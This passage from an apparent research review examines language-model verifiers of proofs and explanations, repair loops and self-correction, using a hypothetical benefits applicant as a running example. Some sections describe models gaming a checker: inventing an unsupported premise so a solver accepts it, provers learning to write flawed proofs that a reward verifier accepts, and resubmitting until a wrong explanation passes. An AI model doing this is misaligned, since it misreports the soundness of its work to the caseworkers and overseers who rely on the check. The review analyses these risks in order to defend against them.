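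Among eleven models tested on 31 doctoral-level problems, those that wrote better proofs also rejected more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), so writing ability had little relation to the overall verification score (0.21). With so few models, only the first correlation is clearly stronger than chance would produce.

Researchers already rely on such verifiers where experts can't read every proof. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent computer science papers and counted a proof as successful if it passed at least two of three checks by GPT-5.5. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs, also written by GPT-5.5, and found them all correct. If 30% of the accepted proofs had been wrong, a random sample of ten would have had only a 3% chance of including no wrong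 proofs. The review covered only accepted proofs, so it doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

One proof in Kong and colleagues' collection is meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The expert marked this step as fatal because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because a largest number could not have a square larger than itself, and only 1 meets this condition.

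The expert also noted an inconsistent sign convention four steps earlier, which is easy to repair. A verifier that rejected the proof over the sign convention would give the right verdict for the wrong reason. This can happen often because a verdict can take only two values, and a verifier that objects to something in most texts will be right to reject many of them. In Mara's case, a verifier might reject the explanation because it cites no payslip. The caseworker could then find the payslip and approve the application without anyone checking whether Mara had moved away.

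To grade each critique, Kong and colleagues had another language model compare it with the expert's notes. For a flawed proof, a critique gets full credit if it finds all the relevant errors and adds no significant false objections. It gets three quarters if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones, half if it rejects the proof mostly for the wrong reasons, and nothing if it accepts the proof. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced score under this grading, 65.1.

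GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about 75% of the available credit on average. Half of them may have been fully right and half based on wrong criticisms, or nearly all may have found the fatal error but missed something smaller. Kong and colleagues are right that verdicts alone overstate how well these models check proofs, but the averages don't show how often the criticism was wrong. The score of 65.1 is also fairly generous, because a badly reasoned rejection still earns half credit.

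Hard2Verify shows a similar gap between detecting an error and locating it. GPT-5 scored 90 at deciding whether a solution contained any error, but 70 at naming the first wrong step. The latter score rose to 76 when Pandit and colleagues instead asked it to label every step and took the first one it marked wrong as its answer.

### Checking smaller pieces

In a long proof, a verifier can easily lose track of what an earlier step established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewriting the proof before checking it. A language model divides the proof into modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, all in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any others the module relies on are correct. These dependencies must not be circular. A final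 call to the model turns the objections from these checks into a verdict, which can be more or less strict.

In one competition solution, an AI system proved that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. In a later lemma, it wrongly inferred from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set could contain 1 and −2. The rewriting put the earlier result next to the lemma, and the verifier caught the error.

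Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular method with an ordinary prompt, using the same model for both. On Hard2Verify, after eight runs, both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false objections per proof. They also collected 100 mathematics papers containing errors that their authors later acknowledged. The modular method found more of these errors than the ordinary prompt, but even with eight runs both missed roughly 40%. On 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors, a single run of the modular method found about 16 and the ordinary prompt about 13, with similar precision. All three comparisons favour the modular method, but the last rests on a difference of about three errors.

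Rewriting a proof can change its meaning, just as translating a statement into a formula can drop a condition such as "continuous". A model that tidies up a proof might repair the flaw it is supposed to find. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have the model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences. Without this comparison, the results were worse but still better than with the ordinary prompt.

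Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the verifier expand each step in detail instead of looking for faults. A step that asserts $a_i$ is valid if

$$\Gamma_i \cup \Sigma_i \vdash_{\mathcal{T}_i} a_i$$

Here $\Gamma_i$ contains what the proof has assumed or established so far, $\Sigma_i$ contains any substantial results from outside the proof, $\mathcal{T}_i$ is routine background such as basic logic, and ⊢ means that the assertion follows. The verifier has to write out $\Gamma_i$, $\Sigma_i$ and $\mathcal{T}_i$, give a proof or precise source for each outside result, and explain why that result applies. It can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific error, and it must re-examine that supposed error before rejecting the proof. It accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and it rejects the proof after five rounds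 without progress.

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems. It caught all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. Given each whole proof in a single prompt, GPT-5.4 caught an average of 7.7 flawed proofs and accepted 8.3 valid ones over three trials. A simpler method, which went through each proof sentence by sentence without the strict rules, caught 9 and accepted 9. Both step-level methods got 18 of 21 right, which does not support Sun's claim that the rules are indispensable. The rules may help catch flawed proofs while causing more valid ones to be rejected, but the two methods' results differ by only one flawed proof and one valid proof. Even a verifier that misses one flawed proof in five would catch all 10 about 11% of the time.

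Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from published discussions of these proofs. That is plausible, but the model used in Sun's own method might also have seen such material in training. Sun discarded runs if the source of the problems appeared in their logs, but this filter would not catch everything a model had memorised.

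The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model checks reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues gave one model several prompts for judging the same set of proofs. With one prompt, it accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With another, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. They also found that judging proofs step by step did not improve the results, so dividing up the text is probably not enough to help.

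Some ways of using more computing time improve checking. Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's score at labelling steps from 61 to 75 by letting it reason for longer, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a smaller model made almost no difference. Kong and colleagues had more success with a stricter rule, under which a verifier they had trained accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. This cut false acceptances from 23% to 15% of flawed proofs, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. The checks evidently tend to miss the same errors, because if their mistakes were independent, a flawed proof would pass all eight only about eight times in a million.

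### Training a better verifier

Kong and colleagues trained that verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and on proofs that models had repaired. They used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The verifier caught 72% of flawed proofs when they rewarded agreement with both the experts' verdicts and their reasons, and 67% when they rewarded only agreement with the verdicts. On 94 proofs not used in training, the complete system scored 82 and GPT-5.5 scored 71.

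Expert annotations are expensive, so *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from Lean, a proof-checking program, instead. Claude models wrote proofs in which each sentence of prose came with a matching step in Lean's language. The models could not see whether Lean accepted these steps, so they could not fix their mistakes. Lean then checked the steps in order. Sentences before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". Another model call filtered out failures caused only by how the Lean code was written.

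The resulting collection has 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 contain an error according to these labels. A verifier trained on it takes only the prose as input, so checking a new proof requires no Lean code. This avoids translating someone else's argument into logic, the step where the systems in the previous section often failed.

A small model trained on these labels scored 72.8% on Hard2Verify, where the score is the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. The same model scored 63.1% when trained on an older set of human labels for shorter solutions. Training it only to solve problems did not make it a better verifier. When the trained verifier had to choose one of 16 proofs for an Olympiad-level problem, it chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, a modest practical gain over the 32.4% for a random choice.

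Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the four scored between 81% and 86% on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues had reported 89.7% for the older GPT-5 on the same measure. Newer models have not obviously solved the problem, but the prompts differed, so the lower scores don't show that verification has got worse.

The labels are also less certain than a formal check would suggest, because a Lean step can fail even when the sentence beside it is right. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 examined 47 proofs labelled incorrect and found no error in 20 of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that were mostly false alarms, but in each of the two largest kinds they kept, Opus 5 had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps correct and justified. Opus 5 may have missed some real errors, so the true share of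 bad labels could be lower.

A verifier's errors matter more if it also supplies the reward for training a prover, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, because the prover may learn to write flawed proofs that the verifier accepts.

### What careful checking costs

A verifier can reduce its mistakes by declining to answer when it is unsure, but somebody then has to deal with the unanswered questions. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps. Language models judge each step, and the system tries to repair any they reject, then either certifies the answer or declines to.

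The system was tested with small open models on 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with three runs per question. Answering every time would have produced about 56 right answers and 44 wrong ones per 100 attempts. The system instead certified 35 answers, of which about 31 were right and 4 wrong, and left 65 attempts unanswered. Accuracy on the answers given therefore rose by 31 percentage points, from 56.3% to 87.6%. On problems from a school mathematics competition it rose by 46 points, but the system answered only 21% of attempts. On an easier set, where the models were already right at least 93% of the time, the gain was at most 5 points and the system declined between 13% and 27% of attempts.

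Repeated sampling is a much simpler way to choose which questions to answer. The model attempts the same question several times, and the system gives an answer only if enough of the attempts agree. Step-by-step checking used about as much output text as eight attempts. With eight attempts, the sampling system answered 35 of the 100 GPQA questions and got 29 of them right, or 82.9%. The difference from the 87.6% accuracy of step-by-step checking has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the experiment does not show which method is more accurate. With 30 attempts, which used about 1.6 times as much total text as the verifier, the sampling system answered 41% of questions and got 92.7% of those right. On this evidence, someone who wants only a reliable answer has little reason to use step-by-step checking.

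Certification could justify its extra work by supplying a checked explanation, which agreement among samples does not. But when Gupta and colleagues asked outside language models to audit the certified chains of reasoning, the models accepted only 61% to 68% of them. In 25 of the 105 certified cases, the answer was right but the main auditor rejected the reasoning. Some of these rejections may be mistaken, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each chain and no person checked their verdicts. Smaller open models accepted about nine chains in ten, but they agreed on which ones to reject hardly more often than chance would predict.

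A decline is also weaker evidence against an answer than it appears. In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended without any judge seeing an argument, because the system failed to put the reasoning into the required form. If a benefits office treated such a decline as a finding against Mara, it would penalise her for the system's formatting error.

### When experts disagree

GPQA extends the evidence beyond mathematics, but each of its questions has an accepted answer. Lawyers, doctors and policy analysts often disagree about both the answer and which reasons are good. If two experts agree on 80% of explanations, a verifier that always matches one expert will disagree with the other 20% of the time, so its measured rate of false acceptance depends partly on which expert wrote the labels.

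Sun's verifier rejected three valid mathematical proofs because they relied on unwritten conventions. Two of them divided by matrix entries that specialists assume are positive, but the stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero. Legal arguments and clinical notes probably rely on many more unwritten conventions, so a strict verifier would reject a lot of good reasoning and a lenient one would accept arguments with real gaps.

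Tests also differ in how strictly they treat missing justifications. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' verifier beat the one trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. It lost by 8 points on the fifth, which counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. That benchmark's problems are also easier, which may have favoured the human labels.

Test designers often deliberately exclude cases on which experts disagree. Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 research-level solutions, left out those from one error-prone AI system, and kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Requiring agreement makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes the cases most like a legal or policy dispute. Barkallah and colleagues expect modules with explicit premises to help in other fields, such as the empirical sciences, though they tested only mathematics.

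Checking what follows from a disputed assumption, once someone has written it down, seems to be the part of a verifier's job most likely to carry over. A lawyer and a caseworker may disagree about whether two months away breaks Mara's continuous residence. A verifier could still report that the explanation works only if the absence does not break her residence, and leave that decision to them.

If a step fails because a premise is missing, Gupta and colleagues' system can add a "convention" to the record and certify the answer on that basis. On GPQA, 52 of the 54 answers it certified without conventions were right, compared with 40 of the 51 it certified with them. Some conventions are harmless choices of units, but one narrowed the question to quantum field theories, which could change its meaning. The two groups contain different questions, so the conventions may not have caused the errors,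 but a reviewer with little time would still do well to read the conventions first.

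## Can a model repair an explanation after a verifier rejects it?

If a verifier rejects Mara's explanation because two years in total need not be continuous, the caseworker can send that objection to the model and ask for a new version. The verifier checks each new version until it accepts one, the model withdraws its answer or the attempts run out. If the verifier accepts a version, the model may have fixed the explanation, or it may have produced one with a flaw that the verifier missed.

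### Repairs guided by a theorem prover

*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Explanation-Refiner, a loop built around Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The system starts with a premise, a conclusion and an explanation made up of sentences meant to connect them. A language model translates the explanation into axioms, which Isabelle takes to be true, and turns the premise and conclusion into a theorem. The model has up to three tries to fix any syntax errors, and then writes a proof step by step. If a step fails, the model receives that step, the error message and its own plan for the proof, and rewrites the explanation. The system also drops sentences that the proof doesn't need. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

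In one example, the premise describes a woman perusing a photo album and the conclusion is that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. Isabelle could not complete the proof, so the model split the explanation into two facts: a woman can be called a lady, and a photo album is a type of book. The proof failed again. The model then added that a woman perusing a photo album is with a book, and the proof succeeded.

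Quan and colleagues had models repair explanations written by people, using 100 items from each of three datasets. Explanations in e-SNLI, which covers everyday scenes, have one sentence. Those in QASC, a set of science questions, usually have two, and those in WorldTree, another science set, have up to 16. GPT-4's revisions raised the share that Isabelle could verify from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

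Weaker models repaired few of the WorldTree explanations. Llama 2 70B repaired 3%, and Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small repaired 5% each, compared with 29% for GPT-3.5 and 35% for GPT-4. But much of the difficulty was in translating the sentences into logic. When GPT-4 did the translation and Llama 2 still made the repairs, Llama 2's success rate on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%. Many of Isabelle's rejections therefore had little to do with the explanation itself, and the starting figure of 2% on WorldTree doesn't mean that 98% of the human explanations were bad.

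A successor, Faithful-Refiner, parses each sentence's grammar before translating it. It also tests whether the axioms contradict each other and asks a language model whether words such as "all" are too strong. If several automatic provers fail to find a proof, the model drafts one in small steps to help the system find the missing step. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) compared the two systems using the same four models in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. The table shows the share of explanations that Isabelle verified before and after repair, with the 2024 result for GPT-4 in the first row.

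| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 (2024) | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o | 31% → 71% | 4% → 26% | 2% → 13% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Explanation-Refiner, Llama 3.1 70B | 23% → 51% | 4% → 18% | 2% → 15% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o mini | 13% → 30% | 3% → 20% | 0% → 4% |
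| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39% → 89% | 10% → 79% | 9% → 56% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |
| Faithful-Refiner, Llama 3.1 70B | 36% → 78% | 11% → 68% | 6% → 52% |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o mini | 32% → 77% | 12% → 71% | 5% → 47% |

The new system also needed fewer rounds. On QASC, the average across the four models fell from 4.31 to 3.0. The side-by-side comparison may overstate the improvement, because Explanation-Refiner did much worse with GPT-4o in 2025 than with the older GPT-4 in 2024. The new system's 79% on QASC is 53 points above Explanation-Refiner's 2025 result of 26%, but only 24 points above its 2024 result of 55%.

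Telling the model where the proof failed helped a lot on long explanations. When GPT-4o was told only that the proof had failed, its final score on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%. On e-SNLI it fell only from 89% to 83%, presumably because a one-sentence explanation leaves little doubt about where the fault is.

### Finding the missing premise or inventing it

A solver rejects Mara's explanation because it lacks one premise, that she never moved away. A model with access to her file could look for evidence. If it found a lease and an electricity bill for every month from March 2023 to June 2025, it could add the premise and cite the documents. A model could also add the sentence "Mara has not moved away since March 2023" without looking for evidence. Both repairs give the solver the same formula, ¬*MovedAway(mara)*, so it accepts both.

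Suppose that Mara did spend August and September 2023 in another city. The model that looks for evidence finds two months with no electricity use, so it can't repair the explanation. It should withdraw the conclusion or ask the caseworker whether the absence counts as a break. The model that invents the premise still passes the verifier. Precise feedback makes inventing a premise easier, because it identifies the sentence the model has to add.

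Explanation-Refiner is vulnerable to the same problem because every sentence the model adds becomes an axiom, but human reviewers found few false additions. All the repaired explanations for e-SNLI and WorldTree were consistent with common sense. On QASC, 1.82% of GPT-4's repaired explanations and 2.27% of GPT-3.5's contained a false sentence (one explanation for each model). A typical error was an overgeneralisation, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. A few repairs, mostly on WorldTree, only restated the premise and conclusion.

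These results are less reassuring than they look, because Quan and colleagues built the conclusions for QASC and WorldTree from the correct answers. The model only had to explain true conclusions, so true connecting sentences were usually available. A system that keeps adding sentences until the proof works would probably succeed for many wrong answers too.

A prover's success rate depends little on whether its premises are true. When Quan and colleagues removed Faithful-Refiner's check on words such as "all", the share of verified explanations changed by at most seven points and sometimes rose. But reviewers found errors in the use of such words, comparable to "all animals are mammals", in 4 to 10 percentage points more of the translations.

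### How much good feedback helps

Even a model that receives accurate feedback may fail to use it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a critic that has the correct answer, and the worked solution if the benchmark provides one, writes feedback. A filter masks the correct answer in the feedback. The solver then sees all its earlier attempts with the feedback on each and tries again, up to ten times.

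The nine tasks were two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two trivia sets (TriviaQA and PopQA), two broad exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), five-digit multiplication, and the same multiplication in base 16. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. In the first, the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the solver's own model saw the right answer and wrote a critique. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique. Replacing the first kind with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score from about 47% to 73% on AIME and from about 86% to 96.5% on GPQA.

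All the solvers still ended below the attainable score, which is the score they would have reached by acting on all the feedback, adjusted for feedback that was itself poor. The best ones stayed 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024, or roughly five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Both versions of Claude learned ordinary five-digit multiplication almost perfectly, but no model got above 20% on the base-16 version.

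The GPQA scores are weak evidence of whether solvers understood the critiques. Each question has four options, so a solver that crossed off every rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt without reading any explanation of its mistakes. Solvers fell short of 100% partly because, on multiple-choice tests, they often returned to the same one or two options even after the critic had rejected them.

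To find out why errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude never solved on four of the tasks. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to a failure to use good feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. But one of the published examples, from Llama 4 Scout, is debatable. Scout gave the defensible answer that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The critic replied that a different crop came first, without naming it or offering evidence. Scout repeated its answer, but it had no good reason to change it.

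The causes of this resistance remain unclear. It did not depend on how confident the solver had been, how familiar the subject was or how many reasoning steps the problem needed, and different models resisted correction on different questions. Making the solver's output more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the critic had already rejected helped more, but scores still fell short of the attainable level. Discarding rejected answers would raise the chance of a correct answer even for a solver that ignored the critique.

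The solvers revised only wrong answers, so Jiang and colleagues also never tested what happens when a verifier rejects a correct one, as would happen in any real loop. Such rejections can be common. The verifier from the earlier arithmetic accepts 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right in 90 cases out of 100, that verifier rejects 9 correct explanations and 8 wrong ones. A model that revised after every rejection would change more good explanations than bad ones, so it is useful for a model to sometimes keep a rejected explanation. We don't know how often it should, or whether current models are more likely to do so when they are right.

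More recent results on feedback are more encouraging. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases in which a real user had objected to a model's response. They left out matters of taste, such as a user wanting a vegan recipe but not saying so at first. Models then revised each response with or without seeing the objection. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the issues without the objection and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

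Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took 500 good responses and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error. In one kind, similar to the gap in Mara's explanation, the response leaves out a crucial condition. For example, a database command deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Across all the planted errors, feedback that explained how to fix the problem raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for Qwen3-8B. On a smaller set, Qwen3-8B fixed more errors as the feedback became more specific: 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when also told how to fix it.

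These results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much a single round of feedback helps, while Jiang and colleagues measured how far models remain from using all of it. Even with instructions for the repair, Qwen3-8B left 22% of the planted errors unresolved.

The planted errors are better evidence than the real conversations. In both cases a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the revision had dealt with the feedback. For real conversations, this standard rewards a revision that follows the user's objection even if the objection is mistaken, so a model that is given the objection has an obvious advantage. The judge also agreed poorly with a human annotator in a sample of 63 real conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).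 On planted errors, kappa was 0.81.

A judge may also fail to detect a successful repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with the help of feedback, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the revisions made with and without feedback, without mentioning the feedback. It chose the corrected revision only 55% of the time. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favoured. A loop that uses such a judge to choose between drafts could therefore discard a draft that fixes Mara's explanation and keep a better-written one that doesn't.

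### Returning a reason or challenging one claim

In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) used one language model to explain the behaviour of other machine-learning models and a second to check the explanations. Standard tools can measure, for example, how much working hours, occupation and age each influence a model's income predictions, but most people find the output hard to read. The first language model turns the numbers into prose, and the second compares the prose with the numbers. If the second model rejects the description, it returns a reason, such as that working hours should come first instead of second, and the first model tries again.

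Four pairs of models, each with a writer and a verifier, worked on 65 faulty descriptions per pair. Within ten rounds, the verifier had accepted 63 revised descriptions in three of the pairs and 64 in the fourth. The best pair, with gpt-oss 20B as writer and Qwen3 30B as verifier, finished about three quarters of its descriptions in one or two rounds. The verifiers may have accepted some descriptions that were still faulty.

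In a separate experiment, Mermigkis and colleagues labelled the descriptions themselves and measured how often verifiers accepted wrong ones. Qwen3 30B accepted 27 of 209 wrong descriptions by gpt-oss 20B, or 13%. (The paper's text says that the verifier blocked 164 of the 209, but its counts give 182.) About 22% of all the descriptions were wrong, compared with under 4% of those that Qwen3 30B accepted. DeepSeek-R1 14B accepted 200 of the same 209, so with that verifier the loop would nearly always stop at the first draft and leave the errors in place.

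For the best pair, most of the quick acceptances were probably genuine repairs. If every revision had been wrong and had a 13% chance of passing, only 24% of explanations would have passed within two rounds. Over ten rounds, however, about 75% would have passed without any repair, so the late acceptances are weaker evidence of repair. The task was also fairly easy to check, because the verifier had all the relevant numbers. To check Mara's explanation as easily, a verifier would need her complete residence record.

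In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the verifier can question one claim instead of rejecting the whole explanation. The prover gives an answer with three to five supporting claims, and the verifier can accept it, reject it, or ask about the least justified claim. The prover then defends that claim or changes its answer, and the exchange can last up to twelve verifier turns. In Mara's case, the verifier might ask what shows that she lived here continuously. If the prover can only repeat that she moved in over two years ago, the caseworker learns that continuous residence is the weak point in the explanation.

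Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as highly reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. A change may well correct a mistake, but it also shows that the prover was unsure. On 198 GPQA questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers met this condition. Of those, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. When the verifier had to ask at least one question before accepting, 65% of answers qualified and 89.9% of them were right.

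Accepting Sonnet's answer only when eight independent attempts all agreed was simpler and did slightly better. The attempts agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The version with a compulsory challenge used about six model calls per question instead of eight, but its main advantage is that it leaves a record of which claims the prover had to defend. Sedoc and colleagues scored only the final multiple-choice answer, so we don't know how often the surviving claims were true.

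The verifier also needs enough knowledge to produce useful questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the answers that Haiku accepted without a change were right 15.2% of the time, while the others were right 22.3% of the time. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted answers were again right more often than the others (59% against 31%). The method assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer, and a prover that tried to fool the verifier could defeat it.

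### How the risk grows with resubmission

With ten independent attempts, a model defending a wrong conclusion has an 89% chance of getting past a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong explanations. If the verifier accepts only 5%, the chance is still

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A verifier that looks strict on a single attempt therefore accepts 40% of persistent errors. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, it would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong explanations per attempt.

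Suppose 80 of 100 benefit decisions are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the explanations for right decisions and 5% of those for wrong ones. After one attempt each, it has accepted explanations for 72 right decisions and 1 wrong one, so nearly 99% of the accepted decisions are right. After ten attempts, it has accepted explanations for practically all 80 right decisions and 8 wrong ones, and that share falls to 91%.

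Adding challenges within a single attempt makes a false claim less likely to be accepted. If a false claim survives each challenge with probability *q*, it survives *T* independent challenges with probability $q^T$. When *q* is 0.55, five challenges reduce the risk to about 5%. The prover has to survive every challenge in an attempt, but it needs only one successful attempt, so unlimited restarts can undo this benefit. Sedoc and colleagues, who allowed up to six attempts in one experiment, warn that restarting until the verifier accepts would make the final verdict look more reliable than it is.

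Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can make the total risk lower or higher. If the model resubmits much the same text, as the solvers in *Feedback Friction* often did, the verifier will probably reject it for the same reason. In the extreme case, the 5% of wrong explanations that the verifier accepts contain errors it can never detect, and it rejects the other 95% every time the model resubmits them unchanged. The total risk then stays at 5% however many attempts the model makes.

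Feedback can push the risk of a wrong explanation passing above 40%. Each rejection shows the model a flaw that the verifier noticed, which the model can avoid in its next version. If the chance of passing doubles each time, from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%, a wrong explanation has a 59% chance of passing within four attempts. Revision may improve an explanation for a right conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, no revision can make the explanation right, so the model can only replace the flaws with ones that the verifier misses.

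The loop therefore needs a limit on attempts. The caseworker should also be able to see how many there were, because an explanation that passed on the seventh attempt deserves a closer look than one that passed on the first. The model should also be able to withdraw its conclusion. If it can only resubmit, it will keep producing new arguments for decisions that the evidence doesn't support.

Another safeguard is to compare each version with the last and require a source for every new premise. A program can list the new sentences, but a person has to read the sources. In Mara's case, this would distinguish the repair that cites her electricity bills from the one that only asserts she never left.

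Withholding detailed feedback would make it harder for the model to work around the verifier, but it would also prevent many honest repairs, as GPT-4o's fall from 56% to 17% on WorldTree suggests. It is probably better to give full feedback during the loop and leave the final decision to a separate verifier that gives no feedback and checks the explanation only once. If that verifier also accepts 5% of wrong explanations, and its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, the 40% risk falls to 2%. The real figure would be higher because two language models are likely to miss some of the same errors. For that reason, a person with access to the records would make a better final check than another model.

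## Can a model find and fix its own errors before a verifier sees them?

Each resubmission gives a wrong explanation another chance to pass, so it would help if models corrected their drafts before a verifier checked them. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information about whether or where it erred. For Mara's explanation, the model would have to notice that something is wrong, find the error in the step from "over two years" to "qualifies", and fix it.

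A model can succeed at detecting, locating or fixing an error and fail at another of these tasks. It might notice that an explanation is wrong but blame the wrong step, or find the step with the gap but fill it with an invented premise. It can also fix an error without detecting it, because a model told to check its work may solve the problem again and reach a different answer.

### Why a second look may not raise accuracy

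Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones. If it also changes 4 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises only to 81%. If it changes 8, accuracy falls to 77%.

More generally, let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

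$$(1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

With *r* at 25%, a model that starts at 80% accuracy breaks even if it spoils 6.25% of its right answers. A model that starts at 95% breaks even at only 1.3%, so a more accurate model can spoil a much smaller share of its right answers before revision lowers its accuracy.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that an early study by Huang et al. in 2023 found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Kamoi et al. argued in 2024 that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate models' ability to correct themselves.

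Some of the earlier gains had depended on access to the true answers. If an experimenter uses the answer key to choose which answers the model revises, or to stop the revisions once an answer is right, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. The accuracy of the model in the example would then rise from 80% to 85%, even if it would have dropped to 77% without the key. A caseworker has no answer key, so she would get the 77%.

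### Which tasks benefit

More recent studies find real gains, but the gains vary a lot with the task and the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its answer over several rounds. In CoVe, it writes and answers questions that test its draft. RCI also prompts the model to criticise and improve its answer, and Reflexion has it write notes on its failed attempt before it tries again. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over several models.

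| Method | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH (competition maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 18.6% | 75.1% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Self-Refine | +22.1 | +6.7 | +5.3 | +1.1 |
| CoVe | +18.9 | +4.2 | +5.8 | −1.4 |
| RCI | +1.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | +0.7 | −10.1 | −18.8 | −16.1 |
| Reflexion with tools | +8.3 | +6.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |

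The large gains on GPQA may overstate how much the reasoning improved. The starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than bad reasoning, such as a missing or unreadable choice. On GSM8K, a single attempt with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0%, about the same as Self-Refine and CoVe. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, gained little on most tasks, probably because it already does some checking before it answers.

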